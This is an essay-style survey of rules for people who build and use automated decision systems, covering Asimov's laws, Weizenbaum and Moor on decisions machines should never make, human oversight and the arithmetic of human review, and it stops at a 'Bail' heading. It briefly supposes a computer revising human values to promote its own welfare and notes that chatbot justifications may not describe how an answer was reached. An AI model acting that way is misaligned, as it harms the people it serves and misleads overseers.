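# Rules for people who use decision-making machines

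## What do the rules say, and to whom are they addressed?

An automated decision system is a machine whose output determines, or helps determine, what happens to a person, such as whether she gets a loan, a benefit payment or a job interview. Since the early 1990s, engineers, lawyers and philosophers have been writing short lists of rules for the people who build, sell and use such machines. Two rules are central. Under the non-delegation rule, machines should inform human decisions, not replace them. Under the no-harm rule, nobody may use a decision system in ways that harm its users or the people it decides about. The priority rule, a companion to the no-harm rule, puts users' rights above producers' rights when the two conflict. These rules have no founding code. Some of the writers had robot toys in mind, others search engines or chatbots, and none of them wrote down all three rules.

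### Why the rules are for people

Most of the writers start from science fiction. In a 1942 story, Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws. A robot must never injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless that would break the first law. It must protect its own existence, unless that would break either of the other two. Asimov's stories describe how these laws fail, but many emerging laws on artificial intelligence (AI) mention them, as De Cooman and Petit noted in *Asimov for Lawmakers* (2023).

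Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, read the stories in which the laws fail as thought experiments in engineering, and concluded that no set of rules can reliably constrain a robot's behaviour. Words such as "harm" and "human" are too vague for a machine to apply without judgement, and every fix makes the laws longer and harder to follow. He thought the content of the laws would be more useful as guidelines for information technologists, who could apply them from a system's first design through to its maintenance.

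A British group also addressed its rules to people instead of robots. In September 2010 two research councils held a retreat at which technologists, lawyers, artists and social scientists drafted five rules. The rules went online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) formally published them in *Principles of robotics*. The group had a practical reason for leaving the robots out. It doubted that a robot could know all the ways in which a person might come to harm, or obey orders that confuse even people. That reason is weaker now, since an ordinary chatbot can handle instructions that would have defeated any robot of 2010. The group's deeper reason does not depend on what machines can do. It argued that robots are tools, and that a person has to answer for the damage a tool causes. A robot has no money to pay compensation and no licence to lose. An injured person who wants compensation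 needs to know whom to ask, so the group suggested a register of responsible persons, modelled on Britain's register of car keepers.

Hedlund and Persson (2024), in *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics?*, give a philosophical argument for addressing the rules to developers. To be responsible for an outcome, an agent must have some control over whether it happens and must be aware of what she is doing, including whether it is right or wrong. They argue that present machines do not understand what they are doing, however well they perceive their surroundings. They therefore reword each of Asimov's laws as a duty of developers, such as the duty "to see to it that" an algorithm injures nobody. They allow that a conscious machine, if one were built, could itself be responsible.

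The legal scholar Jack Balkin argues that talk of laws for machines hides who holds power. In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2016), posted on the blog Balkinization, he announced three laws of his own and warned against the "homunculus fallacy", the false belief that a little person with good or bad intentions sits inside the program. In his view, a government or business is behind the program, and it usually knows far more about the people it governs than they know about it. Pasquale, a lawyer, observes in *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from his 2020 book, that laws for the people who build robots are closer to how real lawmaking works.

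### Five parties to one loan

Suppose a software firm builds a program that scores loan applications from 0 to 100, and a bank buys it. A self-employed roofer applies to the bank for a loan to buy a van. The software firm is the producer, the party that designs, builds or sells the system. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system into use. The loan officer who receives the score and acts on it is the operator. The roofer is the affected person, the one the decision is about, and he may never use the program or know that it exists.

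That leaves the user, which is an ambiguous term. The firm's sales staff would say the user is the bank, because the bank pays. The bank's technicians would say it is the loan officer, because she logs in every morning. The bank's advertisements promise a quick answer, which suggests that the user is the roofer applying for a loan. Suppose the program marks down irregular incomes and turns away many self-employed people who would have repaid. If the bank is the user, a ban on harming users forbids very little here, because the bank loses some interest but may save more than that in wages. If the loan officer is the user, the ban covers a screen designed to nudge her to agree with the program when she will be blamed for the decision. Refusing the roofer a loan breaks the rule only if he counts as a user or if the rule also protects affected persons.

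It helps to reserve "user" for the person the system is meant to serve. The loan is still a hard case, because a scoring program serves the bank at least as much as the applicant. A priority rule that mentions only users might give the roofer no claim against the software firm.

The rule texts use "user" loosely. Boden and colleagues give users duties but also treat them as people to be protected. Their rules are for "designers, builders and users", and they warn that users may make a robot do things its designers did not foresee, yet their fourth rule protects vulnerable users from deceptive design. This matters little for a robot toy, because the child who plays with it is also the one it may fool. At the bank, the loan officer would have the duties, while the roofer would need the protection.

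Clarke distinguishes more carefully between the owner, whom people assume to be a system's main beneficiary, the users (roughly, the operators at the bank) and "other affected parties", whose interests he thought the least likely to count. Hedlund and Persson mention designers, developers, operators, deployers and users, but for brevity group them all as developers and users. Their laws name only developers. Under that wording, a bank that buys its program ready-made looks like a user, and every duty falls on the software firm. Balkin uses "operators" to mean the businesses that run algorithms, so his operator is the bank, not the loan officer.

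### The main texts

The set includes four more texts. In 2009, Murphy and Woods, whose work Hedlund and Persson summarise, proposed three alternative laws that leave responsibility for a robot's safety with people. They also doubted that a robot should always rank below every human, since nobody wants it to obey a hacker. The 23 Asilomar AI Principles are associated with the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) asked several researchers about the principle on human control. A group made up mostly of academics drafted TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019), which more than 1,000 people have signed. Susam Pal (2026) wrote *Three Inverse Laws of AI* for people who use chatbots, and calls the laws "inverse" because they bind the humans.

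| Text | Date | Addressee | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | 1993–94 | Information technologists and their professional bodies | Use the substance of Asimov's laws as design guidelines; keep decisions with people unless they are fully structured; consider everyone with a stake |
| Murphy and Woods, as Hedlund and Persson report them | 2009 | The people responsible for a robot | Take responsibility for its safety; build it to respond to people according to their roles |
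| Boden and colleagues | Drafted 2010, online 2011 | Those who design, sell and use robots | No robots designed mainly to harm, national security excepted; respect for law and privacy; safety and security; no deception of vulnerable users; a legally responsible person for each robot |
| Asilomar principle on human control, in Conn | 2017 | Humans in general | Choose how and whether to delegate decisions, for ends that humans have chosen |
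| Balkin, on Balkinization | Lecture 2016, article 2017 | Businesses and organisations that use algorithms | Good faith towards end-users, clients and customers; duties to the public; no pushing of costs onto the public |
| Vienna Manifesto, TU Wien | 2019 | Academics, industrial leaders, politicians, professional societies | Keep decisions that may affect human rights with people; use machines only as support |
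| Pasquale | 2020 | People who build robots | Complement professionals; do not counterfeit humanity; do not intensify arms races; show who created, controls and owns the system |
| Hedlund and Persson | 2024 | AI developers, in a wide sense | See to it that an algorithm injures neither humanity nor any person, obeys authorised people, and survives as its developer intended |
| Pal, *Three Inverse Laws of AI* | 2026 | Everyone who uses AI | Do not treat AI as a person; do not trust it blindly; stay responsible for the consequences |

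None of these texts is law. Boden and colleagues said they did not intend to write "hard-and-fast laws" and hoped to start a debate. In *Humanizing Automation* (2021), a review of Pasquale's book for Issues in Science and Technology, Ben Shneiderman admired the book but called principles "insubstantial weapons" against some of the most profitable companies in history. He wanted regulators with deadlines and penalties. New lists still appear. *The railway and the balloon* (net.wars, 2026) reports one by Ota and Rikiya Yamamoto, who set out to update Asimov's laws.

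### Three strengths of the non-delegation rule

An organisation can use a machine's output in two ways. In decision support, a person makes the decision and considers the output along with other information. In delegation, the organisation gives the machine authority to decide, so its output takes effect unless someone stops it. If the bank shows the loan officer a score of 41 beside the roofer's accounts and she decides, that is decision support. If every score under 50 triggers a refusal letter, the bank has delegated the decision, even if the officer can recall the letter.

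Clarke sorted decisions by how fully people can spell them out in advance. A structured decision follows a known algorithm, using defined data with defined relationships, and is a candidate for automation once someone has weighed the cost and the risk. An unstructured decision stays with people. A semistructured decision is also a person's task, but the machine gathers data and models the alternatives. Clarke wrote that delegating anything less than a fully structured decision "invites errors and mishaps". He recognized that progress turns unstructured decisions into structured ones, and that the reverse sometimes happens. For example, a family of viruses might mutate so fast that the reference data in a diagnostic system fall behind, and doctors would have to take the decision back.

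At its strongest, the non-delegation rule permits no machine decisions at all. The Vienna Manifesto takes this position in one sentence: "Automated decision making systems should only support human decision making, not replace it." Pasquale's first law, that machines should complement professionals and not replace them, is worded similarly but covers only professional work. Its purpose is to keep meaningful jobs for people, so at the bank it would protect the loan officer before the roofer. Pasquale does not object to robotic meatcutters and would give dangerous or degrading work to machines.

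Hardly anyone can mean the strongest version literally. The psychologist Joshua Greene pointed out to Conn that a walking robot has to place its own feet, because no person will choose every angle of every movement. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, told her that machines already made over 85% of stock trades and ran power plants and traffic lights, often too fast for anyone to follow. The Vienna drafters probably did not mean it literally either, since their broad sentence comes just after a narrower one.

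The narrower sentence contains the middle version, under which people must continue to make, and answer for, every decision with the "potential to affect" individual or collective human rights. This is broad, since refusing a loan could affect the right not to suffer discrimination, and so could many other routine ways of sorting people. A later plain-language text, the *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* from CAIML, TU Wien's centre for AI and machine learning, is milder. It forbids leaving decisions that can "seriously affect" rights "entirely" to machines. Its examples are policing, welfare, hiring and healthcare, and it does not mention lending. The same passage limits machines to support, although "entirely" might seem to let a program decide as long as a clerk signs.

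The weakest form of the rule lets machines decide if a person can reverse the result. None of the texts contains this as a general rule for automated decisions, but several come close. Clarke argued that someone else must be able to review and override even the most senior decision-maker in a hierarchy. He took the idea from democratic government and applied it to robots in charge of other robots. Boden and colleagues mention off-switches as something for designers to consider. Yampolskiy was content with machine decisions as long as they were good, and wanted people to be able to intervene where a machine's choices differ from theirs.

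Pal places the check earlier: people should verify an output before they rely on it, and verify it more thoroughly when the possible consequences are more serious. Pal concedes that the driver of a self-driving car often has no time to check anything. Timing also matters to the roofer, because if the bank reverses its refusal after a month, someone else may have bought the van.

The Asilomar principle does not fit on this scale because it specifies who may delegate decisions but does not limit which ones. Under it, humans "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", in pursuit of objectives that humans have chosen. Greene found it unclear what would break the rule, since every decision by an AI system is in some sense one that a human delegated. He took the point to be that people should choose consciously which decisions to delegate. The philosopher Patrick Lin told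 Conn that the amount of human control needed depends on the decision.

The Asilomar principle therefore does conflict with the Vienna Manifesto. If the bank's board votes to let the program refuse applicants on its own, it complies with the Asilomar principle but breaks the Vienna rule, if a refusal can affect rights. The roofer had no vote, and the word "humans" doesn't specify whose choice counts. Other entries in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* do restrain the board by requiring systems to be compatible with human dignity and rights. Those entries concern how the system treats the roofer, though, and still let the board delegate the decision to a machine.

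Clarke and the Vienna signatories would disagree about the roofer too. If the bank decides loans by fixed arithmetic on income and debt, the decision is structured and Clarke would consider automating it. For the signatories, the arithmetic doesn't matter once rights are at stake. Hedlund and Persson are closer to Clarke. They consider the machine's lack of awareness "a good reason not to hand over complex decisions to robots", which makes complexity the test. The British principles and Balkin's three laws contain no rule against delegating decisions to machines.

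### The no-harm rule and the priority rule

More of the texts support some form of the no-harm rule, but they protect different people. Boden and colleagues forbid robots designed "solely or primarily to kill or harm humans", except for national security, and want design processes that assure safety. Their first rule concerns the designer's intentions, whereas the no-harm rule concerns what people do with a system once they have it. Refusing the roofer would not break their first rule, since nobody built the scoring program to hurt him. Hedlund and Persson protect every human being from inaction as well as injury, and place humanity as a whole above the individual. They test the idea on recommender algorithms that damage democracy. Balkin's third law protects the general public from businesses that shift their costs onto it.

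Nobody in this group states the priority rule outright. Balkin comes closest, with special duties of good faith and fair dealing towards end-users, clients and customers, but these duties fall on whoever runs the algorithm, which would be the bank, while the priority rule is about the software firm. Clarke objected to the habit of treating a system's owner as its main beneficiary. He proposed equality instead, a lesson he took from Asimov's laws, which favour no class of humans, "not even a robot's owner". That would mean treating producers and users equally.

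The British drafters put people above producers in one place. Their draft had secured the right of manufacturers and owners to build "self-defence" into a robot, such as taser shocks against theft or vandalism, but Boden and colleagues record that the group deleted the phrase. The deletion protects thieves and vandals rather than users.

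## Are there decisions a machine should never make?

If error were the only problem with machine decisions, the non-delegation rule would be temporary, lapsing for one kind of decision after another as engineers reduced the errors. The stronger versions of the rule need a reason that holds even when the machine is right. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), offered one in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, and philosophers have argued about it since.

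### Weizenbaum's prohibition

Weizenbaum had himself worked on automation. In the 1950s he joined General Electric to work on a system that processed cheques for the Bank of America, according to *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023). At MIT he wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords and rephrased it as a question. People spoke to it in intimate terms even though it understood nothing, and some enthusiasts thought such programs could make up for a shortage of therapists. According to *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), Weizenbaum was astounded, and the book grew out of his attempt to understand that reaction.

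*Computer Power and Human Reason* separates deciding from choosing. Just Tech's page on the book describes deciding as a computation, which people can ultimately program, and choosing as the product of judgement, which can take in non-mathematical factors such as emotions. In these terms, the bank's program can decide that the roofer's score of 41 falls below the cut-off of 50, but only a person can choose to turn him away. Weizenbaum did not want to apply the word "judgement" to computers at all. In a passage that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, he wrote that a computer reaches its decision by logic alone, so only one outcome is possible. This is an odd objection to using a computer as a judge, because people in court generally hope that the same facts will get the same answer.

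The distinction alone does not forbid anything, so Weizenbaum needed a further claim. He granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these may even be correct, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concluded that the limits on using computers depend on what people ought to do with them, not on what computers can do. But a few lines later he argued that because nobody "now" has a way of making computers wise, people ought not "now" to give them tasks that demand wisdom. That reason would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer, so it doesn't match the permanent limit he stated first.

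John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly and took it to claim that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied this and said he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He argued that a computer's intelligence must remain alien "with respect to a certain range of human affairs" because its dealings with the world, from which it learns, differ from a human being's. The book had gone further in one passage, calling machine intelligence alien to every authentic human concern. The narrower claim is easier to believe, but someone still has to decide which human affairs it covers.

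The example Weizenbaum defended at most length was psychotherapy. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with a machine therapist that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it does in the process. He feared that a machine's patient would come to regard himself as a mere object, and that the practice would spread an image of human beings that would do human culture more harm than it could bear. He compared this to surgeons, who have to distance themselves from a patient in order to cut. After many years, some of them see everyone that way, including themselves.

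These are testable predictions. If patients of machine therapists turned out to think no worse of themselves than other patients do, and their culture came to think no worse of people, the objection would lose most of its support. So his best-developed case depends on consequences, even though he claims more generally that no consequences could make the machine's bases for deciding acceptable.

*Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) reduced the book's argument to two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because parts of human experience cannot be put into a language. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them. Buchanan,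 a computer scientist at Stanford, thought the first premise was not easy to apply. He added that, pushed to extremes, the view would rank the worst human decision-makers above the best possible program. He preferred the mathematician Norbert Wiener's advice to "render unto man the things which are man's" and leave the computer its own, though this advice does not specify which things belong to each.

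Angus was more sympathetic, and his criticism is more damaging. Weizenbaum explains at length what calculation leaves out, but Angus finished the book wondering what concept of judgement could replace calculation. Without such a concept, it is hard to apply a rule that reserves decisions requiring judgement for people.

### Moor's reply

*Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) proposed treating most of the dispute as a question of evidence. Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, first had to show that a computer can make a decision at all. In the narrow sense, making a decision is just selecting something, as when someone picks a card for a conjuror. In the broad sense, it means finding the possible courses of action, evaluating them, and selecting one on that basis. A sceptic might say that a computer decides only in the narrow sense, the way a tossed coin does.

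Moor's counter-example was Arthur Samuel's program for playing checkers. A complete search of the game would involve perhaps 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, so the program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula whose terms stood for features of the board. It adjusted the weights of the terms as it played, sometimes against itself, and eventually beat a champion. A person could use the same formula, only more slowly. Moor did not require consciousness either, since drivers in heavy traffic make complicated decisions while thinking about something else. Samuel's program does everything on the list for the broad sense, but it did not choose winning as its goal, and the conclusion Moor later reaches depends on a similar point.

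Another sceptic might say that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do it. Moor thought this confused the ability to decide with the power to decide. Many Americans may have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Voters use the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. The bank's scoring program has the same ability whether the loan officer reads its score or the score triggers a refusal letter, but the bank has given it power only in the second case. Moor wrote that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control", and he insisted on the word "decision" because people who avoid it tend to underrate what they are handing over.

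That left the question of how well computers decide. Logic sets some limits. For example, no computer can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually halt. But people seem to face the same limit, so Moor thought the useful comparison was between computers and people, one activity at a time. He argued that how well a computer can perform a given intellectual activity is essentially an empirical matter, that people can gather evidence about it, and that for most activities, as of 1979, nobody knew whether computers would ever match human beings. He set aside any machine that might count as a person, to keep civil rights out of the discussion.

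This put Moor at odds with both the optimists and the skeptics about machine intelligence. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had announced in 1958 that machines could already think, learn and create, and would cover the whole range of human problems "in the visible future". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought further significant progress extremely unlikely. Moor agreed with Dreyfus that computers of the day were much worse than people at handling ambiguity, and gave a pun as an example: "Christopher Columbus had global recognition which no computer has ever had". A present-day chatbot can explain the pun, which is progress that Moor's position allowed for but Dreyfus's forecast did not.

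A claim that a decision-maker is competent needs evidence, and Moor distinguished two kinds: its record and the justifications it gives. Justifications matter more, and the record less, when the standards for a decision are fuzzier. Under clear standards, every decision is plainly right or wrong, so someone's record of picking horses shows how competent they are, however good or bad their justifications. Under fuzzy standards, some decisions are hard to classify as right or wrong. Nobody can count how many "correct" grades a professor has given, but a colleague can ask why an essay got a B and judge the answer.

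He thought computers could already pass a test of the second kind. MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections, often before anyone had firmly identified the bacteria. It had over 200 rules, each pairing conditions with a conclusion or an action, and it could show the doctor why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. The figure measures agreement with experts, who also disagreed with one another about some therapies. Where standards are fuzzy, such agreement may be the only measure available, which makes it hard to show that a machine decides better than the experts do.

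The roofer's loan involves both kinds of question. There is a clear standard for whether he would repay, though the bank's record is incomplete because it never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid. The question of whether it is fair to hold an irregular income against a self-employed man is fuzzy, and counting defaults will not settle it.

Inspecting the program can provide further evidence. Moor considered this useful but not necessary in principle, since we trust competent people without inspecting their brains. He also saw little point in asking whether a computer decides on the same basis as a person, because the answer depends on how one describes the activity. The checkers program, for example, looks ahead as a human player does but evaluates positions differently.

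This is a problem for Weizenbaum's argument about unacceptable "bases". Moor replied that if the bases are the computer's internal workings, Weizenbaum had not shown why different workings must be unacceptable. If they are the justifications it could offer, a computer might conceivably support its rulings with detailed precedents and "a superb philosophical theory of justice". That may never happen, but it is not impossible. Moor also thought that Weizenbaum's objection that computers are alien confused lack of information with lack of competence. A doctor from abroad may treat a society's members better than they can treat themselves, and a computer that never has an infection may be very good at making decisions about infections.

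I think Moor wins the argument about impossibility.

Weizenbaum wrote "always and necessarily", so a single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute his claim. Moor could accept Weizenbaum's weaker claim that no computer of the time was fit to judge anyone.

Moor also demanded evidence from people who trust computers too readily. He thought "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence at the task. He imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when it had only worked out which fifth of the staff had the least seniority.

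### Three maxims and one prohibition

Even a competent machine might be the wrong one to make a decision, so Moor considered three general rules about what computers should never decide, and rejected them all. The first would keep computers from making any decision that people want to make themselves. This rule has some appeal, because a computer that told people which shoe to put on first would make their lives worse, however competently it chose. But if a computer's diagnoses saved many lives, the pleasure of making one's own medical decisions would not outweigh the lives saved.

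Moor's second candidate rule would bar computers from decisions that people make more competently. But he thought some work was so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it could justify slightly worse decisions, and gave prolonged space travel as an example.

The third maxim, that computers should never make decisions people cannot override, is close to the weakest form of the non-delegation rule. Moor asked his readers to suppose that computers drove cars far more safely than people did, and that accidents soared whenever people overrode them. There would then be a persuasive case for removing the override. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that a right to override can lead to harm, and that the harm may fall on other people on the road.

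Moor replaced the maxims with a case-by-case test: people should use a computer to decide when that serves their values and goals better than the alternative. Because the test depends on those values and goals, his one prohibition was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or the priorities among them. He had in mind things like human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. By definition, people have no further goals they could use to judge a change in these. A computer free to revise them might promote computer welfare in ways that harm people. Moor thought people would lose little by the prohibition, because they rarely change their basic values anyway.

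Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that anyone can comply with it because of the nature of values and the way they are intertwined with computer decision-making. For example, the bank's program uses a cut-off of 50, which strikes a balance between refusing people who would have repaid and lending to people who will not. A lower cut-off would help the roofer and cost the bank money. If programmers let the program find its own cut-off, it will settle that balance even though nobody told it to decide a question of value.

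A defender of Moor could answer that the cut-off is not a *basic* value, because the bank chose profit as the goal and the program worked out the means. But Moor also reserved the priorities among goals for people, and a cut-off that trades the bank's losses against applicants' chances looks very much like a priority. On a narrow reading, his prohibition forbids only things that hardly anyone proposes, such as letting a computer abolish the value of human life, while a broad reading covers most decisions worth automating. Johnson's objection shows that "people set the values, machines apply them" poorly describes what happens at the bank, and that someone there has to look for the values inside the program. It doesn't show that machines should decide less.

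### Transferring authority and abdicating it

Moor concluded that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent a computer is and why it should decide. In *Computers in control* (1999), Kuflik works out what that involves. He distinguishes six senses of "responsible", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists: causing an outcome, performing a function, being morally accountable, deserving praise as a responsible sort of person, having the duties of a role, and having oversight. A computer can cause outcomes and perform functions. Kuflik asks how much responsibility accountable people may hand over to it without keeping oversight.

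He concludes that they may hand over a lot, but not the oversight. A person can reasonably defer to a human or computer with greater expertise, as patients defer to doctors. But she must still be prepared to review, at least periodically, whether the expert is working as authorised, and to withdraw the authority if it is not. If she gives up that review too, she has abdicated rather than transferred the decision.

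Periodic review is different from the power to override each decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Ladd held that people must keep the ability to step in and take back control where a computer's error could be disastrous. Moor's example of the cars supports the opposite view. Periodic review seems better than either position. Passengers could lose the steering wheel while a regulator studied the accident figures every year and kept the power to take the cars off the road. Review works less well for the roofer, because a yearly check of the bank's program may help next year's applicants but won't get him his van.

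Review also requires people who know enough to carry it out. Kuflik warns that if we rely on programs until we lose touch with the human experience and insight behind them, we magnify our fallibility instead of correcting it. If no one left at a bank has ever assessed a loan by hand, the bank can still count defaults, but it may not notice that its program leaves out a relevant question. However, Rooksby (2009) argues that "epistemic enslavement" to expert systems is very common and does not automatically destroy a person's intellectual or moral autonomy.

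Kuflik also makes an objection that doesn't depend on reliability. Some tasks, such as choosing a present for a friend or doing the daily crossword, are ones a person should do herself even if a computer would do them better. This is persuasive, but it applies equally to handing the task to a helpful secretary. It also concerns decisions people make about their own lives, whereas the loan officer is making a decision about the roofer's.

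### If the machine decided better

Suppose a machine has a better record than the people it would replace, on a measure everyone accepts. Whether or not many real systems fit this description, the assumption lets us separate objections to a machine's poor performance from objections to letting a machine decide at all.

The objection that machines are incompetent does not hold against a machine with a good record. Ladd, the objection's best defender, thought computers were better at fast, accurate processing over long periods, and people were better where surprises are likely and judgement is needed. A good record covers only past cases, and the next may be unlike any of them, as with Clarke's mutating viruses. But if people handle surprises better, it makes sense to send them the surprising cases and leave the rest to the machine. People would still have a duty to keep testing it, which is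 Kuflik's review again. In sentencing or psychiatry, the objection may persist because there is no agreed measure that would prove the machine better, though there is none that would prove the judge better either.

The objection that machines lack moral understanding is harder to answer. Martin Peterson, a philosopher quoted in Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* (2025), holds that AI can mimic human decision-making but cannot truly make moral choices. Moor would answer that good decisions from a machine without understanding are still good decisions. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, grants this but objects that a computer cannot wrong anyone, because it cannot grasp the weight of moral reasons without consciousness, pain and emotion. Accusing it of injustice would be almost as absurd as accusing a heart attack of violating someone's right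 to life. Victims would lose the chance to confront a wrongdoer about what he did to them, which can matter a great deal to them.

She separates original decisions, which set the rules, from derivative ones, which apply them, as a referee applies the rules set by a sport's governing body. When a hospital nurse follows flawed guidelines and puts a woman with chest pain too low in the queue, the blame goes to whoever wrote the guidelines. She would therefore let computers make derivative decisions, provided that a person accepts responsibility for them. She thinks judges mostly make derivative decisions, so she would allow machines in the courtroom, which Weizenbaum opposed.

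Someone always chooses to use the machine, so the roofer can resent the bank's board for adopting the program, as long as the board understood what it was adopting. If the program found its own way of weighing irregular incomes, the directors have approved a rule that none of them could state, and Johnson's difficulty returns. So Alrawashdeh's objection still applies to a machine that decides better, but as a limit on who may set the rules. It would not apply to a machine that could feel and understand, an exception she allows even though she says computers can never be moral agents.

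In 1972 Weizenbaum wrote, in a passage that Berry quotes, that people would have "no basis on which one can challenge" the machine's output. MYCIN partly addressed this problem, since its explanations gave the rules that had actually produced its advice. Buchanan, who worked on it, argued that a program becomes less dangerous when it can show its line of reasoning and people can query its assumptions. That is harder now with systems such as ChatGPT, whose chain of reasoning, as Berry's *Judging Computation* notes, is often opaque. A chatbot can produce a fluent justification on request, but that justification may not describe how the chatbot actually reached its answer.

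Human reasons can be suspect too. *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges*, a law-review article, calls judges "preeminently capable of rationalizing their results". Still, a judge's published reasons are useful even if she thought of them afterwards, because the losing side can attack them on appeal and other litigants can hold her to them. An institution could treat a machine's reasons in the same way. A program that is right about most applicants may still be wrong about the roofer, and without its reasons he can't find out where. So the objection holds against any machine that gives no reasons, however accurate, but designing the machine to give its true reasons would answer it.

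The objection from dignity has the best chance of surviving, since it doesn't depend on results. Weizenbaum's version, that a person is dehumanised whenever others treat her as less than a whole person, is too broad. Buchanan pointed out that people sometimes want to be anonymous, as when they vote, and a clerk who applies a points table to loan applicants ignores the whole person as much as a program does. The AI researcher Henry Thompson has a narrower version, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that a computer should not judge us unless it can recognise that it shares in humanity with us, because otherwise it lacks compassion and cannot take responsibility for its decision. His argument at least explains why a prison sentence differs from a credit score.

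Peter Asaro makes a related argument about weapons. People have rights to life and to due process, and in his view an exception that permits killing requires a human to judge that the particular killing is legitimate. A commander cannot hand that judgement to a machine, however accurately it tells soldiers from civilians, because identifying a target correctly doesn't settle whether killing him is legitimate.

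The best reply to these arguments is to compare how many people each system would harm. If a machine court convicted half as many innocent people as a human court, banning it in the name of dignity would send people to prison whom the machine would have acquitted, and it is hard to see how that respects them. Moor suggested that some of the most humanistic decisions may come from decision-makers that are not human. Defenders of the ban can answer that a human judge could consult the machine and still pronounce the sentence, keeping a person in the role without losing accuracy. Whether accuracy would be preserved depends on how often the judge overrides the machine when it is right.

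If a human judge often convicted innocent people whom a machine would have cleared, defenders of the dignity objection would have to accept those wrongful convictions openly. It would still be the only objection that is fully an objection to a machine deciding at all. But it covers a narrow range of decisions. It is most plausible when an authority punishes, confines or kills someone who has no say in who decides. A roofer who could choose between an accurate program and a loan officer with a low opinion of roofers might well pick the program, and letting him do so would not insult him.

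## Do decisions improve when a person has the last word?

Many defenders of the non-delegation rule expect it to improve decisions as well as protect dignity. They think a person who has seen the machine's answer will decide better than the machine would alone. Moor held that a computer's competence should be judged by evidence, and the same is true of a computer and a person working together.

### When a review helps

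Suppose the loan officer reviews every answer the bank's program gives and may change it. She does good when she turns a wrong answer into a right one, and harm when she turns a right answer into a wrong one. Her review therefore lowers the error rate only if the share of the program's errors she corrects, times its error rate, exceeds the share of its right answers she spoils, times the rate at which it is right. Write *e* for the program's error rate, *c* for the share of errors she corrects and *s* for the share of right answers she spoils. The condition is then

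*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*)

and the error rate after her review is *e* × (1 − *c*) + *s* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose a bank employee reviews a program's decisions on applications, correcting 40% of its errors and spoiling 5% of its right answers. If the program gets 20 applications in 100 wrong, she corrects 8 of those and spoils 4 of the other 80, which leaves 16 errors. If engineers then improve the program until it gets only 10 in 100 wrong, she corrects 4 errors and spoils, on average, 4.5 right answers. Her review now raises the error rate from 10% to 10.5%, so the bank would do better without it. She is as good at her job as before, but she has fewer errors to find and more right answers to spoil.

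If a reviewer corrects a share *c* = 40% of a program's errors but spoils a share *s* = 5% of its right answers, her review reduces errors only when the program's error rate is above *s* / (*s* + *c*), or about 11%. The error rate after her review stays above 5% however good the program becomes, so she would raise a 1% error rate to more than 5%. To reduce errors in that program while still catching 40% of them, she could spoil no more than about one right answer in 250.

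In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects an error or introduces one, so review helps only if more than half the overrides are right. Two thirds of the officer's overrides are right when the program errs 20% of the time, but slightly under half are right when it errs 10% of the time.

A real reviewer's habits would change as the machine improved. She might override it less, which would lower *s*, but *c* could also fall. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output where mistakes are costly, notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate number of rare targets, and a better machine makes errors rarer. It also cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as the machine becomes more accurate. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, would lower *c* further.

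### Formulas against experts

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, took up a related question in a 1954 book that compared clinical with statistical prediction. Grove and Meehl later defined the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, a person looks over the data and forms a judgement, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the same data into a prediction. They counted 136 studies that compared the two, and the mechanical method was almost always at least as good.

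In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were, on average, about 10% more accurate than human judgment. The formulas were substantially more accurate in fewer than half of the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis).

These comparisons pit a person's predictions against a formula's. They don't test the arrangement the non-delegation rule requires, in which a person sees the formula's answer and may overrule it. Someone who predicts worse than the formula could still improve on it by overruling it rarely and choosing those cases well.

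### Bail

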